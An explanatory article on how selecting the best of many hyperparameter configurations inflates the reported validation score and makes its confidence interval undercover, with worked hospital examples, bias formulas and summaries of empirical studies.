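# Optimistic bias from hyperparameter search: why the best validation score overstates performance, and how to correct the score and its confidence interval

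## What the score of a tuned model is meant to estimate

In hyperparameter search, or tuning, an analyst tries many settings of a machine learning method, scores each one on data not used for training, and keeps the setting with the best score. Analysts often report that score as the performance of the finished model. It is too high on average because they picked it for being high, and the confidence interval reported with it contains the true value less often than its stated level. The size of the error depends on what the score is supposed to estimate, and there are at least three quantities it could be.

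### Models, scores and data

Suppose a hospital has records of 400 past patients. Each record holds twenty measurements and whether the patient came back within a month, which 200 of them did. The hospital wants to predict this outcome for patients it has not yet treated. A learning algorithm uses the records to produce a model, a function that takes a patient's measurements and returns a prediction. A loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over patients is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate, so a model that gets 320 of 400 patients right has an accuracy of 0.80. The model's true accuracy is its accuracy over all the patients the hospital might ever see, which cannot be observed and has to be estimated.

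Many models return a risk score instead of a yes or no, and analysts often evaluate these models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a patient who came back) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two returning patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score 0.6 and 0.2, the returning patient scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUC is defined only for groups of patients, so some of the simpler corrections covered later can't be applied to it.

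Hyperparameters are the settings an analyst must choose before training starts. For example, the k-nearest neighbours algorithm predicts by majority vote among the k most similar training examples, and both k and the measure of similarity are hyperparameters (Raschka, 2018, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*). The weights of a logistic regression are ordinary parameters, because the algorithm finds them itself from the training data. A configuration is one complete set of choices: how to fill in missing values, which measurements to keep, which algorithm to run and with what hyperparameter values. The number of configurations grows quickly. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, got 610 configurations by combining three learning algorithms with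 a handful of feature-selection options.

A model could score perfectly on its training records by memorising them, so analysts split the data by role. They fit models on the training data and compare configurations on the validation data. They keep the test data out of both steps and use them once, at the end. Researchers use these terms more loosely in practice. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that "validation" has several meanings, and they reserve "test" for data with no role in model development. They count any data used to choose hyperparameters as development data, whatever the analyst calls it.

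### Cross-validate, select, retrain

With only 400 patients, setting aside a large validation set leaves much less data for training. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by using each patient for both training and validation, in different rounds. With K = 5, the analyst randomly divides the patients into five folds of 80, trains a model on four folds (320 patients), scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each fold has been used for scoring once. The cross-validated score is the average of the five scores. Every patient gets one prediction from a model that was not trained on them.

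The usual way to tune is to cross-validate every configuration, take the one with the best average score, and train it once more on all 400 patients. The hospital uses that final model. With 100 configurations and five folds, this takes 5 × 100 + 1 = 501 training runs. Students often ask which of the five fold models they should keep, and Tsamardinos and colleagues answer that they should keep none of them.

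*GridSearchCV*, the grid-search tool in the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, does all this in a single call. By default, it runs five-fold cross-validation, retrains a model with the best settings on the whole dataset, and stores the average score for those settings as `best_score_`. The documentation describes that number as the mean cross-validated score of the "best_estimator", but it is the average score of five other models with the same settings. The returned estimator was trained on every record, so no held-out record is left to score it. The tool also calls the averaged fold scores `mean_test_score`, although they are validation scores by the definitions above.

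Estimates don't need to be as accurate for ranking configurations as for reporting performance. In Raschka's example, three models have estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If every estimate were ten points lower, the order would be the same and the analyst would choose the same model, but reporting its accuracy as 65% would be badly wrong.

### Three quantities behind one number

The hospital most naturally wants to know how often its model will be wrong about future patients. That rate is the error of the delivered model, the specific function produced from its 400 records. A different 400 records would have produced a different model with a somewhat different error.

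The error of a configuration is the average error of the models its settings produce across all possible training sets of 400 patients. Researchers comparing two algorithms want this average because it doesn't depend on the luck of one sample. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) treats the error of a single fitted model as a random variable, since it depends on the training set, and the error of the configuration as a fixed number. Both depend on the hyperparameter values.

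Cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to different samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the delivered model. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) proves a strong form of this for ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a linear model, when the noise is normally distributed. Given the patients' measurements, the cross-validated score is statistically independent of the delivered model's error. This is because the error depends only on the model's fitted coefficients, the score depends only on the residuals (the gaps between fitted and observed outcomes), and coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting. If a second hospital had patients with identical measurements but freshly drawn outcomes, its cross-validated score would be as good a guide to the error of the first hospital's model as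 the first hospital's own score.

The theorem covers one method under one set of assumptions, and the gap it describes does not always matter. If the number of measurements stays fixed while the number of patients grows, the delivered model's error approaches the average so fast that the difference becomes negligible next to the noise in the estimate. The gap persists when the number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of patients, and Bates and colleagues still found it in a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features. It is also possible to estimate the individual model's error. To do this, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combined one model's score on its own held-out data with the scores of models from other random splits. In one setting on bike-rental data, the combined estimate had a typical error about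 5% smaller than either source alone. Their examples involve no search over configurations.

A search introduces another quantity, the error of the procedure. This is the average error of the models an analyst would get by running everything, search included, on fresh datasets of the same size. The chosen model can differ between datasets. On these 400 patients the winner might be nearest neighbours with k = 7, while on another 400 the same search might have ended with a decision tree. A second hospital could use the error of the procedure to judge how good a model to expect if it tuned the same way on its own records. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that the search is part of fitting the model and that an analyst must redo it for every new sample. They found that differences due to the search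 were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms, and concluded that comparing algorithms without their search procedures no longer makes much sense.

When an analyst tries only one configuration, the error of the procedure and the error of the configuration are the same. After a search, they are different quantities. A single untouched test set estimates the error of the selected model, while nested cross-validation, which repeats the search inside each fold, estimates the error of the procedure. Baygin and colleagues ask analysts to state which error they want to estimate before choosing how to split the data, but many published scores come without such a statement.

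### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Any of these estimates would vary with the patients tested. Suppose a single fixed model is tested on 400 new patients and is right for 320, an estimated accuracy of 0.80. The standard error measures how much that estimate would typically vary from one batch of 400 patients to the next. For accuracy it is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n), here √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. With 100 patients, the standard error doubles to 0.04 and the interval widens to about 0.72 to 0.88.

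The n in the formula has to be the number of independent cases. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain-wave segments from 30 people, which count as 30 cases if the aim is to predict for new people. Entering 600 makes the interval far too narrow.

The 95% describes the method that produced the interval. If the hospital drew 1,000 fresh batches of 400 patients and computed an interval from each, about 950 would contain the true accuracy. That share is the method's coverage, and the method is accurate when its actual coverage matches the stated 95%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that any single interval either contains the truth or does not. The 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

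Cross-validation breaks one of those assumptions even without tuning. Each patient is used for training in some folds and for scoring in another, so the individual losses are correlated, but the simple formula treats them as independent. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features and one fixed configuration. Intervals meant to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. That is a hard case, with far more features than examples, but coverage can also be poor on ordinary data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Simon Roth, 2026) measured 55% coverage across 2,047 tabular datasets for a common version of the 95% interval, built from the spread of the fold scores. Selecting the best-scoring configuration adds a separate problem.

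### Two errors in opposite directions

The winner's cross-validated score has two opposing biases. It tends to be too low because the fold models were trained on fewer patients than the final model, and too high because the analyst chose it for being the highest.

Suppose a configuration has an average accuracy of 0.79 when trained on 320 patients, as in the search, and 0.80 when trained on all 400. It wins the search with a score of 0.82, the only one of these numbers the hospital sees. That score is 0.03 above the configuration's average accuracy with 320 patients. The selection bias is the average of this excess over many repetitions of the search. Training the final model on the extra 80 patients adds 0.01 to the average accuracy, which offsets part of the excess. The reported 0.82 is therefore 0.02 above the average accuracy of these settings with 400 patients.

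The pessimistic part of the error depends on the number of folds and on how steeply performance is still rising with more data. With 400 patients, each model trains on 200 of them under two folds, 320 under five and 360 under ten. In Raschka's demonstration on 150 iris flowers, a nearest-neighbour model averaged 95% accuracy when trained on half of them and 96% when trained on nine tenths. For models with a fixed number of parameters, Bates and colleagues expect this error to shrink in proportion to 1/n, so it soon becomes negligible compared with the noise. When there are about as many features as examples, it can settle at a constant for a fixed number of folds, and it may be appreciable for methods that select a few features from many.

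Using more folds reduces the pessimism, up to a point. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe how leave-one-out cross-validation, which puts one case in each fold, can fail. If a data set has 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and a model always predicts the majority class of its training data, leaving out any case makes the opposite class the majority, so every prediction is wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore 0%, although the true accuracy is 50%. Keeping the class proportions roughly equal in every fold prevents this.

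The pessimism argument assumes that more data make a better model. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, checked this assumption on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of learning curves, which plot error against training-set size, were significantly ill-behaved: either the error rose somewhere as data were added, or the improvement did not show the usual diminishing returns. Only a rising error undermines the pessimism argument, so 14% overstates the problem here. The rate varied by algorithm, from 1.5% for decision trees and 3.0% for random forests to 27.9% for a small neural network and 45.7% for quadratic discriminant analysis. The assumption looks safe for most common algorithms but is worth checking for a few.

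The optimism comes from choosing the configuration with the best score. Every configuration's score is its real performance plus some luck with these particular validation patients, and the top score has usually had good luck. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) calls this the "winner's curse". The study had many pipelines to choose from and used separate data for training, for picking the pipeline and for evaluating it. The optimism grows with the number of configurations and shrinks as the dataset grows. With a single configuration there is none, and the score is, if anything, mildly pessimistic.

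The net error is pessimistic when there are few configurations, few folds and a learning curve that is still climbing, and optimistic when many configurations are compared on a small dataset. Using more folds pushes it further towards optimism, because the fold models are then almost as good as the final one. Tsamardinos and colleagues say that nobody can know in advance which error will be larger in a given case. In their experiments on nine real datasets, with 610 configurations and ten folds, the net error was optimistic for sample sizes of up to 100 and close to zero by 500. They checked each score against the final model's performance on a large reserved set, so the result includes both errors.

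The two biases sometimes cancel, but an analyst can't tell when. They also affect the choice of configuration differently. Training on fewer patients lowers all the scores together, so the ranking mostly stays the same, except where learning curves cross and the best configuration at 320 patients is not the best at 400. Luck varies between configurations, so it can change which one is chosen as well as inflate its score.

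## Why the best validation score is too high and its interval misses

In simple cases, an analyst can calculate how much of a winning score is luck. Suppose the hospital trains 50 configurations on half of its 400 records and scores the resulting models on the other 200. Suppose also that every model has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. The 50 scores will still differ by chance, and the highest, which the hospital picks, will be about 86.4% on average.

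### An unbiased score stops being unbiased when it wins

Each score is unbiased when taken alone. If the hospital scored one particular model on many fresh batches of 200 patients, the scores would average 80%. Picking the higher of two scores introduces a bias. Suppose two models are both truly 80% accurate, and each scores either 78% or 82% with equal chance, independently of the other. The higher score is 78% only when both models score low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 82% otherwise. It therefore averages 81%, one point above the true accuracy of either model.

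The general argument is almost as short. Call the true accuracies of m configurations a₁, …, aₘ and their validation scores s₁, …, sₘ, where the average of each score equals the true accuracy. Now consider whichever configuration is truly best. The highest score in the search is always at least as high as that configuration's score, so it is at least as high on average too:

E[max(s₁, …, sₘ)] ≥ max(a₁, …, aₘ)

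Here E stands for the average over many repetitions. The two sides are equal only if the truly best configuration gets the top score every time, alone or in a tie. Because the maximum is a convex function, this is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average input. Tsamardinos and colleagues use it to prove that cross-validation with tuning is optimistic. They work with losses, where lower is better, so the expected minimum falls below the true minimum. The proof assumes unbiased scores, but not independent errors, normal distributions or equally good configurations.

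The 50 scores are still unbiased as a group, with an expected average of 80%. If the best score averages 86.4%, the other 49 must average about 79.9%.

The inequality compares the winning score with the accuracy of the truly best configuration. A hospital about to use the winner cares more about the accuracy of the winner itself, which may be lower. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in randomised experiments that compare several treatments, and they connect the two comparisons with an identity:

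winner's score − winner's true accuracy = (winner's score − best true accuracy) + (best true accuracy − winner's true accuracy)

The last bracket is the regret, the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong configuration. If the winner scores 86%, its true accuracy is 79%, and the best configuration's true accuracy is 81%, the score is 7 points too high. It is 5 points above the best configuration's true accuracy, and the other 2 points are regret. Selection bias is the average of the left-hand side. When all configurations are equally good, the regret is zero.

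### The size of the bias

With 200 validation cases, each model's score is roughly normally distributed around 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.83 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, then

selection bias ≈ standard error × eₘ

where eₘ is the average of the largest of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 draws it is 2.25. The bias is therefore 2.83 × 2.25 = 6.4 points, which gives the expected best score of 86.4%. Counts of correct predictions are slightly skewed, so the exact answer is about 0.2 points lower.

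| Configurations tried | eₘ | Bias with 200 cases (points) | Bias with 5,000 cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.2 | 1.8 |

The first few configurations add most of the bias. With 200 cases, going from one configuration to five adds 3.3 points, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.7.

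There is no simple formula for eₘ, but it never exceeds √(2 ln m), which is 2.80 for 50 configurations. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be the standard normal errors and θ any positive number. Then e raised to the power θ × max(X₁, …, Xₘ) is at most the sum of e^(θX₁), …, e^(θXₘ), because the largest error supplies one of the terms and the other terms are positive. Each term averages e^(θ²/2), so the sum averages m × e^(θ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by θ, with another use of Jensen's inequality, gives

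eₘ ≤ (ln m)/θ + θ/2

The right-hand side is smallest at θ = √(2 ln m), where it equals √(2 ln m). No step requires the errors to be independent, so under the normal approximation the bias in the hospital's search can't exceed 2.83 × 2.80 = 7.9 points, however the errors are related. A closer approximation for independent errors appears in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs:

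eₘ ≈ √(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + ln 4π − 1.154) / √(8 ln m)

For 50 configurations this gives 2.31, close to the exact 2.25.

More validation data shrink the bias. With 5,000 cases the standard error is 0.57 points, the bias is 1.3 points and the expected best score is 81.3%. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse how the bias builds up as cases are added. They describe it through the winner's surplus, which is the number of correct predictions it has beyond what its true accuracy would give. The surplus averages 12.7 after 200 cases and 64 after 5,000. It grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the bias, which is the surplus divided by the number of cases, falls. The first quarter of the cases produces half of the final surplus, and halving the bias takes four times as many cases.

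The formula so far assumes that the models' errors are independent. But the models in one search are trained on the same records and tend to fail on the same difficult patients. Each of the 50 models gets about 40 of the 200 patients wrong. Two models would share about 8 of those mistakes if their errors were independent, and about 32 if the correlation between their errors were 0.75.

At that correlation, each score's luck has a part that is common to all 50 models, with 75% of the variance, and a part of its own with the other 25%. The common part moves all the scores up or down together. It has no influence on which model wins, and it averages zero over repeated searches. Only the individual part inflates the winning score, and its standard deviation is √0.25 = 0.5 times the standard error, or 1.41 points. The bias is then 1.41 × 2.25 = 3.2 points, half of what it was, and the expected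 best score is 83.2%. For any correlation ρ shared by all pairs, the formula becomes

selection bias ≈ standard error × √(1 − ρ) × eₘ

Negatively correlated errors inflate the best score more than independent errors do. If two models' errors were always exactly opposite, the higher one would average 0.80 standard errors, compared with 0.56 if they were independent. But with many configurations, independence is close to the worst case, as *On the cover time of the emerging giant* points out.

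The same formula affects a common way of reporting searches. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares ways to use the scores of B trials to estimate the average best validation score for a smaller budget of n trials. One estimator sorts the B scores from lowest to highest and gives the i-th score the weight (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ. Plotting the expected best score against the budget shows how much a reported result depends on the number of trials. But because these are validation scores, the curve reflects luck as well as real improvement. For the hospital's 50 equal models, it would climb from about 80% towards 86%, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that longer tuning produces better models.

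### When one configuration is clearly best

For given standard errors and correlations, the bias is largest when all configurations have the same true performance. The winner can never be luckier than the luckiest configuration in the search, and when the configurations are equally good, the winner is the luckiest one.

Suppose one of the hospital's models is truly 90% accurate and the other 49 are still at 80%, with independent errors. The best score among the 49 averages about 86.3%, so the good model usually wins, but in about 7% of searches one of the others beats it. The selection bias falls from 6.4 points to about 0.8. Most of that is regret, because in those searches the hospital ends up with a model that is 10 points worse, an average loss of 0.7 points over all searches. The remaining 0.1 or so is the average amount by which the winning score exceeds 90%. With 5,000 validation cases,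 the good model would practically always win and the bias would disappear.

Ten points is a large gap in a hyperparameter search, and smaller gaps reduce the bias less than one might expect. In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) simulate a choice between three alternatives with equally spaced true values, each estimated with a standard error of 1.

| Spacing of true values (standard errors) | Average overstatement of the winner (standard errors) | Chance of picking the best |
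|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a spacing of one standard error, which is 2.8 points with 200 cases, almost two thirds of the bias remains. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 for that case because of an error in the simulation, so the older figures make the bias seem to fade much faster than it does.

Real searches fall somewhere between these cases, with unequal accuracies and correlated errors. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found inflation that was statistically significant but often small compared with other sources of noise.

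### The interval around the winner

The naive interval is computed as if the winner were the only configuration the hospital tried. With a standard error of 2.83 points, a 95% interval extends 5.5 points either side of the score. For a typical winning score of 86.4%, it runs from 80.8% to 91.9%, which excludes the true value of 80%.

The coverage of this interval follows from the same assumptions as the bias. The interval contains the true value of 80% only if the winning score lies between 74.5% and 85.5%. The winning score is almost never below 74.5%, because all 50 scores would have to be below it, so the interval essentially always contains 80% when no score is above 85.5%. Each score has a 0.975 probability of being below 85.5%, and the errors are independent, so the probability that all 50 scores are below it is 0.975⁵⁰, or 28%. The interval therefore misses the true value in 72% of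 searches, even though the interval for each individual configuration contains it 95% of the time.

A hospital often only wants to know that the accuracy is at least some value, so it would compute a one-sided lower bound, the score minus 1.645 standard errors. Each configuration's bound is correct with probability 0.95, so the winner's bound is correct with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Both figures assume that the standard error is known. In practice, an analyst would calculate it from the winning score, which gives only √(0.864 × 0.136 / 200) ≈ 2.4 points. The formula gives a smaller error the closer the score is to 100%, so an optimistic score also makes the interval narrower. Coverage in the hospital's case drops to about 11% when calculated from the exact distribution of correct predictions.

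Two-sided coverage can also hide the problem when there are few configurations. With two tied configurations, coverage is 0.975² − 0.025², which is exactly 95%, although the winning score is 1.6 points too high on average. Nearly every miss now happens because the interval lies entirely above the true score, so the one-sided bound's coverage is already down to 90%. Two-sided coverage falls to 88% with five configurations, 78% with ten and 8% with a hundred. Correlated errors slow the decline. With 50 tied configurations and a correlation of 0.75, two-sided coverage is about 82%.

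Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same situation with intervals meant to cover the true value 90% of the time. When no candidate was better than the others, the winner's interval covered its true value in only 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. Coverage was 77.9% when the difference between candidates was medium and 88.8% when it was strong. With a strong difference, the same candidate wins almost every time, so the data hardly influence the choice and the interval needs little correction. For cross-validated scores, dependence between folds is a further problem.

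### Why more data does not restore the coverage

For tied configurations, a larger validation set reduces the bias but does not improve the interval's coverage, because the interval narrows by the same factor. The bias is 2.25 standard errors and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the bias is 1.15 times the half-width at any sample size. With 5,000 cases, the typical winning score is 81.3% and the interval runs from 80.2% to 82.4%. It still excludes the true score of 80%, and its coverage is still 28%. Coverage depends only on the number of configurations and the correlation between their errors.

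The estimate is consistent, but its confidence interval is not valid. Berman and colleagues trace the failure to the point where two true values are equal. The maximum function has a kink there, so the best of two sample means is distributed like the larger of two normal variables, which isn't normal, no matter how many observations there are. The ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on resampled copies of the data, fails there too.

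If the configurations differ by a fixed amount, more data do eventually help, because the gap grows relative to the standard error. A gap of one percentage point is 0.35 standard errors with 200 cases, 1.8 with 5,000 and 3.5 with 20,000. So the hospital would need tens of thousands of validation patients before a one-point lead made the naive interval roughly trustworthy. A finer grid would counteract the benefit of more data by adding configurations that differ by even less.

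### Why a wider interval is a poor fix

The hospital could keep the winning score at the centre and widen the interval until it contained the winner's true accuracy 95% of the time. With 50 equally accurate configurations and independent scores, that takes 3.08 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, giving an interval from 77.6% to 95.1%. The upper half adds almost no coverage, because the winner's true accuracy can be above its score only if all 50 scores came out too low, which has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance.

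If the hospital knew that the configurations were tied and independent, it could get a much better interval by moving it down. The winner's true performance would lie between 1.47 and 3.29 standard errors below its score in 95% of searches, which gives an interval from 77.1% to 82.2%. This interval has the right coverage, is less than half as wide as the naive one, and lies entirely below the reported score.

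A fixed shift isn't safe either, because the right amount depends on how close the candidates' scores are. Subtracting 6.4 points from the score of the model that was truly 90% accurate would make it look much worse than it is. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) constructs an interval that adapts to the scores. It corrects fully for selection when all the candidates are close, approaches the ordinary interval when one is far ahead, and extends less far above the winning score than below it.

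A widened interval can also be least reliable when the wrong candidate has won. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a set of candidates in which one was truly four standard errors better than the rest. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval enough for all of them to hold at once with the stated probability. The nominal 90% interval for the winner covered its true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time in the datasets where a wrong candidate won. In those datasets, the naive interval never covered the true value. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that coverage should hold separately for each candidate that might win, though they accept that others may settle for coverage on average, since the stricter standard can make intervals too wide to be useful.

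## How large the inflation is and what reduces it

The formula for the bias depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated and how far apart their true accuracies are, and an analyst rarely knows either. Researchers can instead measure the inflation by comparing the winning models' validation scores with their performance on thousands of reserved or simulated cases. The measured inflation ranges from a few tenths of a percentage point on ordinary benchmarks to 12 points on 40 cases with no signal.

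### Searches on data with no signal

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classifiers on simulated data in which every feature had the same distribution in both classes, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. Each dataset had 20 samples from each class and 6,000 features representing gene measurements. For each of at least 1,000 datasets, they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, trained the best configuration on all 40 samples and measured its true error on 20,000 new samples.

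They did this with two methods. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class whose average profile is nearer, and has one hyperparameter, which controls how many genes count. A support vector machine separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples, and had two hyperparameters here. The winner's cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. Single searches could be much worse than the average: the error came out below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and on 22.2% for the support vector machine. (The abstract gives 38% for the latter, which contradicts the paper's own results table.)

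An error rate near 50% measured on 40 cases has a standard error of about 7.9 points. Tuning the single hyperparameter of shrunken centroids produced a bias of 12.2 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. This is roughly the bias expected from choosing the best of ten equally accurate configurations with independent errors.

Simulated gene data may misrepresent the correlations found in real gene measurements. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, kept the real correlations by shuffling the class labels in two published cancer datasets, which breaks any link between genes and disease but leaves the gene measurements unchanged. The colon dataset had 62 tissue samples and 2,000 genes, and the prostate dataset had 102 samples and 5,908 genes. For each of 20 shuffles, they cross-validated 124 classifiers, built from ten methods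 with different numbers of genes, three ways of selecting the genes and a few hyperparameter values. Across the shuffles, the median error of the best classifier was 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data.

The colon figure is less dramatic than it looks because 40 of the 62 samples were tumours. A classifier that always answers "tumour" has an error of 35.5%, and the lowest error was only 4 or 5 points below that. In the prostate data, where the classes were almost balanced, the lowest error was about 8 points below that of always predicting the larger class. Reporting the best of the 124 classifiers instead of the median lowered the error by 12 points for colon, where the median was 43%, and by 11 points for prostate, where it was 52%.

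Boulesteix and Strobl attribute most of the bias to choosing among methods and less to tuning each one. On the colon data, choosing among the ten methods with the gene selection fixed gave a median error of 34%, and varying every other choice as well lowered it only to 31%. But tuning nearest neighbours alone, over 45 variants, lowered that method's error from 45% to 33%. Either kind of choice produces most of the bias by itself, because the first few configurations tried lower the best error by chance more than later ones do.

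They also ran all 124 classifiers on the data with the true labels, using random subsets of 60% to 95% of the samples. The lowest error stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate at every subset size. Less data made each classifier worse, but it also made the error estimates noisier, which pushed the lowest one down, and the two effects roughly cancelled. If the lowest error holds steady on a smaller sample, that doesn't show the smaller sample is sufficient.

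Repeating a search on shuffled labels shows what it would report from luck alone. Boulesteix and Strobl suggest printing that figure next to the real one. For the colon data, the best error was 31% with shuffled labels and 11% with true ones, so the real result is clearly better than luck. Adjusting the 11% by the full bias measured on shuffled labels would overcorrect, however, because all configurations are tied on shuffled data, which makes the bias larger.

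### Ordinary benchmarks

The bias can be small when there is a real signal and only two hyperparameters. Cawley and Talbot cross-validated a kernel classifier, which predicts by comparing a new case with the training cases, on 13 benchmark datasets. They compared tuning it once on all the data before cross-validating with tuning it afresh inside every fold. Tuning once gave the lower error on all 13 datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. The difference was typically about 0.2 points and at most 1.2 points, on a breast cancer dataset.

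A difference of 1.2 points matters more when comparing classifiers than when judging whether one is accurate enough to use. On the same breast cancer benchmark, three classifiers tuned without this bias had errors of 26.5%, 26.6% and 26.7%. A researcher who tuned one of them the biased way and the others properly would wrongly conclude that it was clearly better. A clinic deciding whether an error of about 27% is tolerable could ignore the difference.

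Simon Roth measured several forms of the mistake on 2,047 binary classification datasets, which had between 100 and 946,799 rows and a median of about 1,900. Each experiment compared a sound five-fold cross-validation with the same workflow containing one deliberate error. In the experiments below, the error was using the test data to make a choice, which turns that data into validation data.

| Choice made on the test data | Average rise in AUC | Datasets where the score rose |
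|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 configurations | +0.040 | 92% |
| Best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 | 92% |
| When to stop training | +0.008 | 76% |

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, so identical settings with different seeds give slightly different models. Choosing the best seed is a search over models that differ only by chance, so reporting its score overstates performance.

These averages are rough. In the first experiment, Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random from the same pool of 19 random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees, so part of the +0.040 is the real advantage of a good model over a random one. The comparison also gave −0.021 when there was only one configuration to choose from and selection could have no effect. The score fell on 80% of the datasets, which is too consistent for noise, Roth's explanation, so the two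 workflows must have differed in some other way as well. The seed figure also varies. In a separate experiment on random forests, the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 and the best of 100 added 0.026. For logistic regression the gain was exactly zero, because its training has only one solution.

### Noise that fades and differences that stay

Roth used the seeds to separate luck from real differences between models. If all seeds of one algorithm have the same true performance, any gain from picking the best seed is luck. Roth scaled that gain and subtracted it from the gain from picking the best configuration. The result estimated how much better the chosen model really was than a random one.

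| Rows per dataset | Gain, best of 10 configurations | Gain, best of 10 seeds | Estimated share due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 8% |

The gain of 0.035 that remains at 100,000 rows is a real improvement from model selection. Some algorithms beat others on these datasets, and more data won't close the gap, so an analyst should not subtract this gain from a reported score. At 2,000 rows, nearly all of the gain would vanish on new cases.

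The general pattern is plausible, but the sharp change between 2,000 and 5,000 rows probably doesn't hold in general. If luck shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the seed gain should fall by a factor of 6.3 between 50 and 2,000 rows and by 1.6 between 2,000 and 5,000. Instead, it fell by 2.6 and then by about 8. The larger sizes also come from fewer datasets, 151 at 5,000 rows against 239 at 2,000, so some of the drop may reflect which datasets were left. Roth also concedes that the split assumes, without testing it, that seeds differ only by noise. A dataset of 5,000 rows is safer than one of 500, but these results don't show that selection bias stops at 5,000.

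For a dataset of typical size, a reasonable guess is that choosing a model freely on the same data used to score it inflates the AUC by a few hundredths. If the hospital requires an AUC of 0.80 before it will use a model, a winning score of 0.82 doesn't show whether the model meets that requirement, but a score of 0.92 probably does.

### An inflated score and a worse choice

An inflated score overstates the model's performance, but it doesn't make the model worse if the search still chose the right configuration. A more serious problem is that continued searching may replace a good configuration with a worse one.

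Cawley and Talbot showed this effect in simulation. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and tuned a kernel classifier step by step to lower its cross-validated error. On average, the cross-validated error fell throughout. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps, then slowly rose as the settings came to fit chance patterns in the sample.

They found signs of the same effect on their 13 real benchmarks, where they compared a simple kernel with one width for all features and a flexible kernel with a separate width for each. The simple kernel is a special case of the flexible one, so a perfectly tuned flexible kernel could never do worse. But the simple kernel had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible kernel did on only one. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible kernel had the better cross-validated criterion (37.0 against 42.6, lower being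 better) but a much worse test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines the two problems separately. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the current winner's validation score and its true performance. Overtuning is how much worse the current winner's true performance is than that of the best configuration that led the search earlier. Suppose three configurations lead the hospital's search in turn, with validation accuracies of 80%, 82% and 84% and true accuracies of 79%, 81% and 80%. The final gap is 4 points and the overtuning is 1 point. If the third configuration's true accuracy were 82%, there would still be a gap of 2 points but no overtuning, because each new leader would be truly better than the last.

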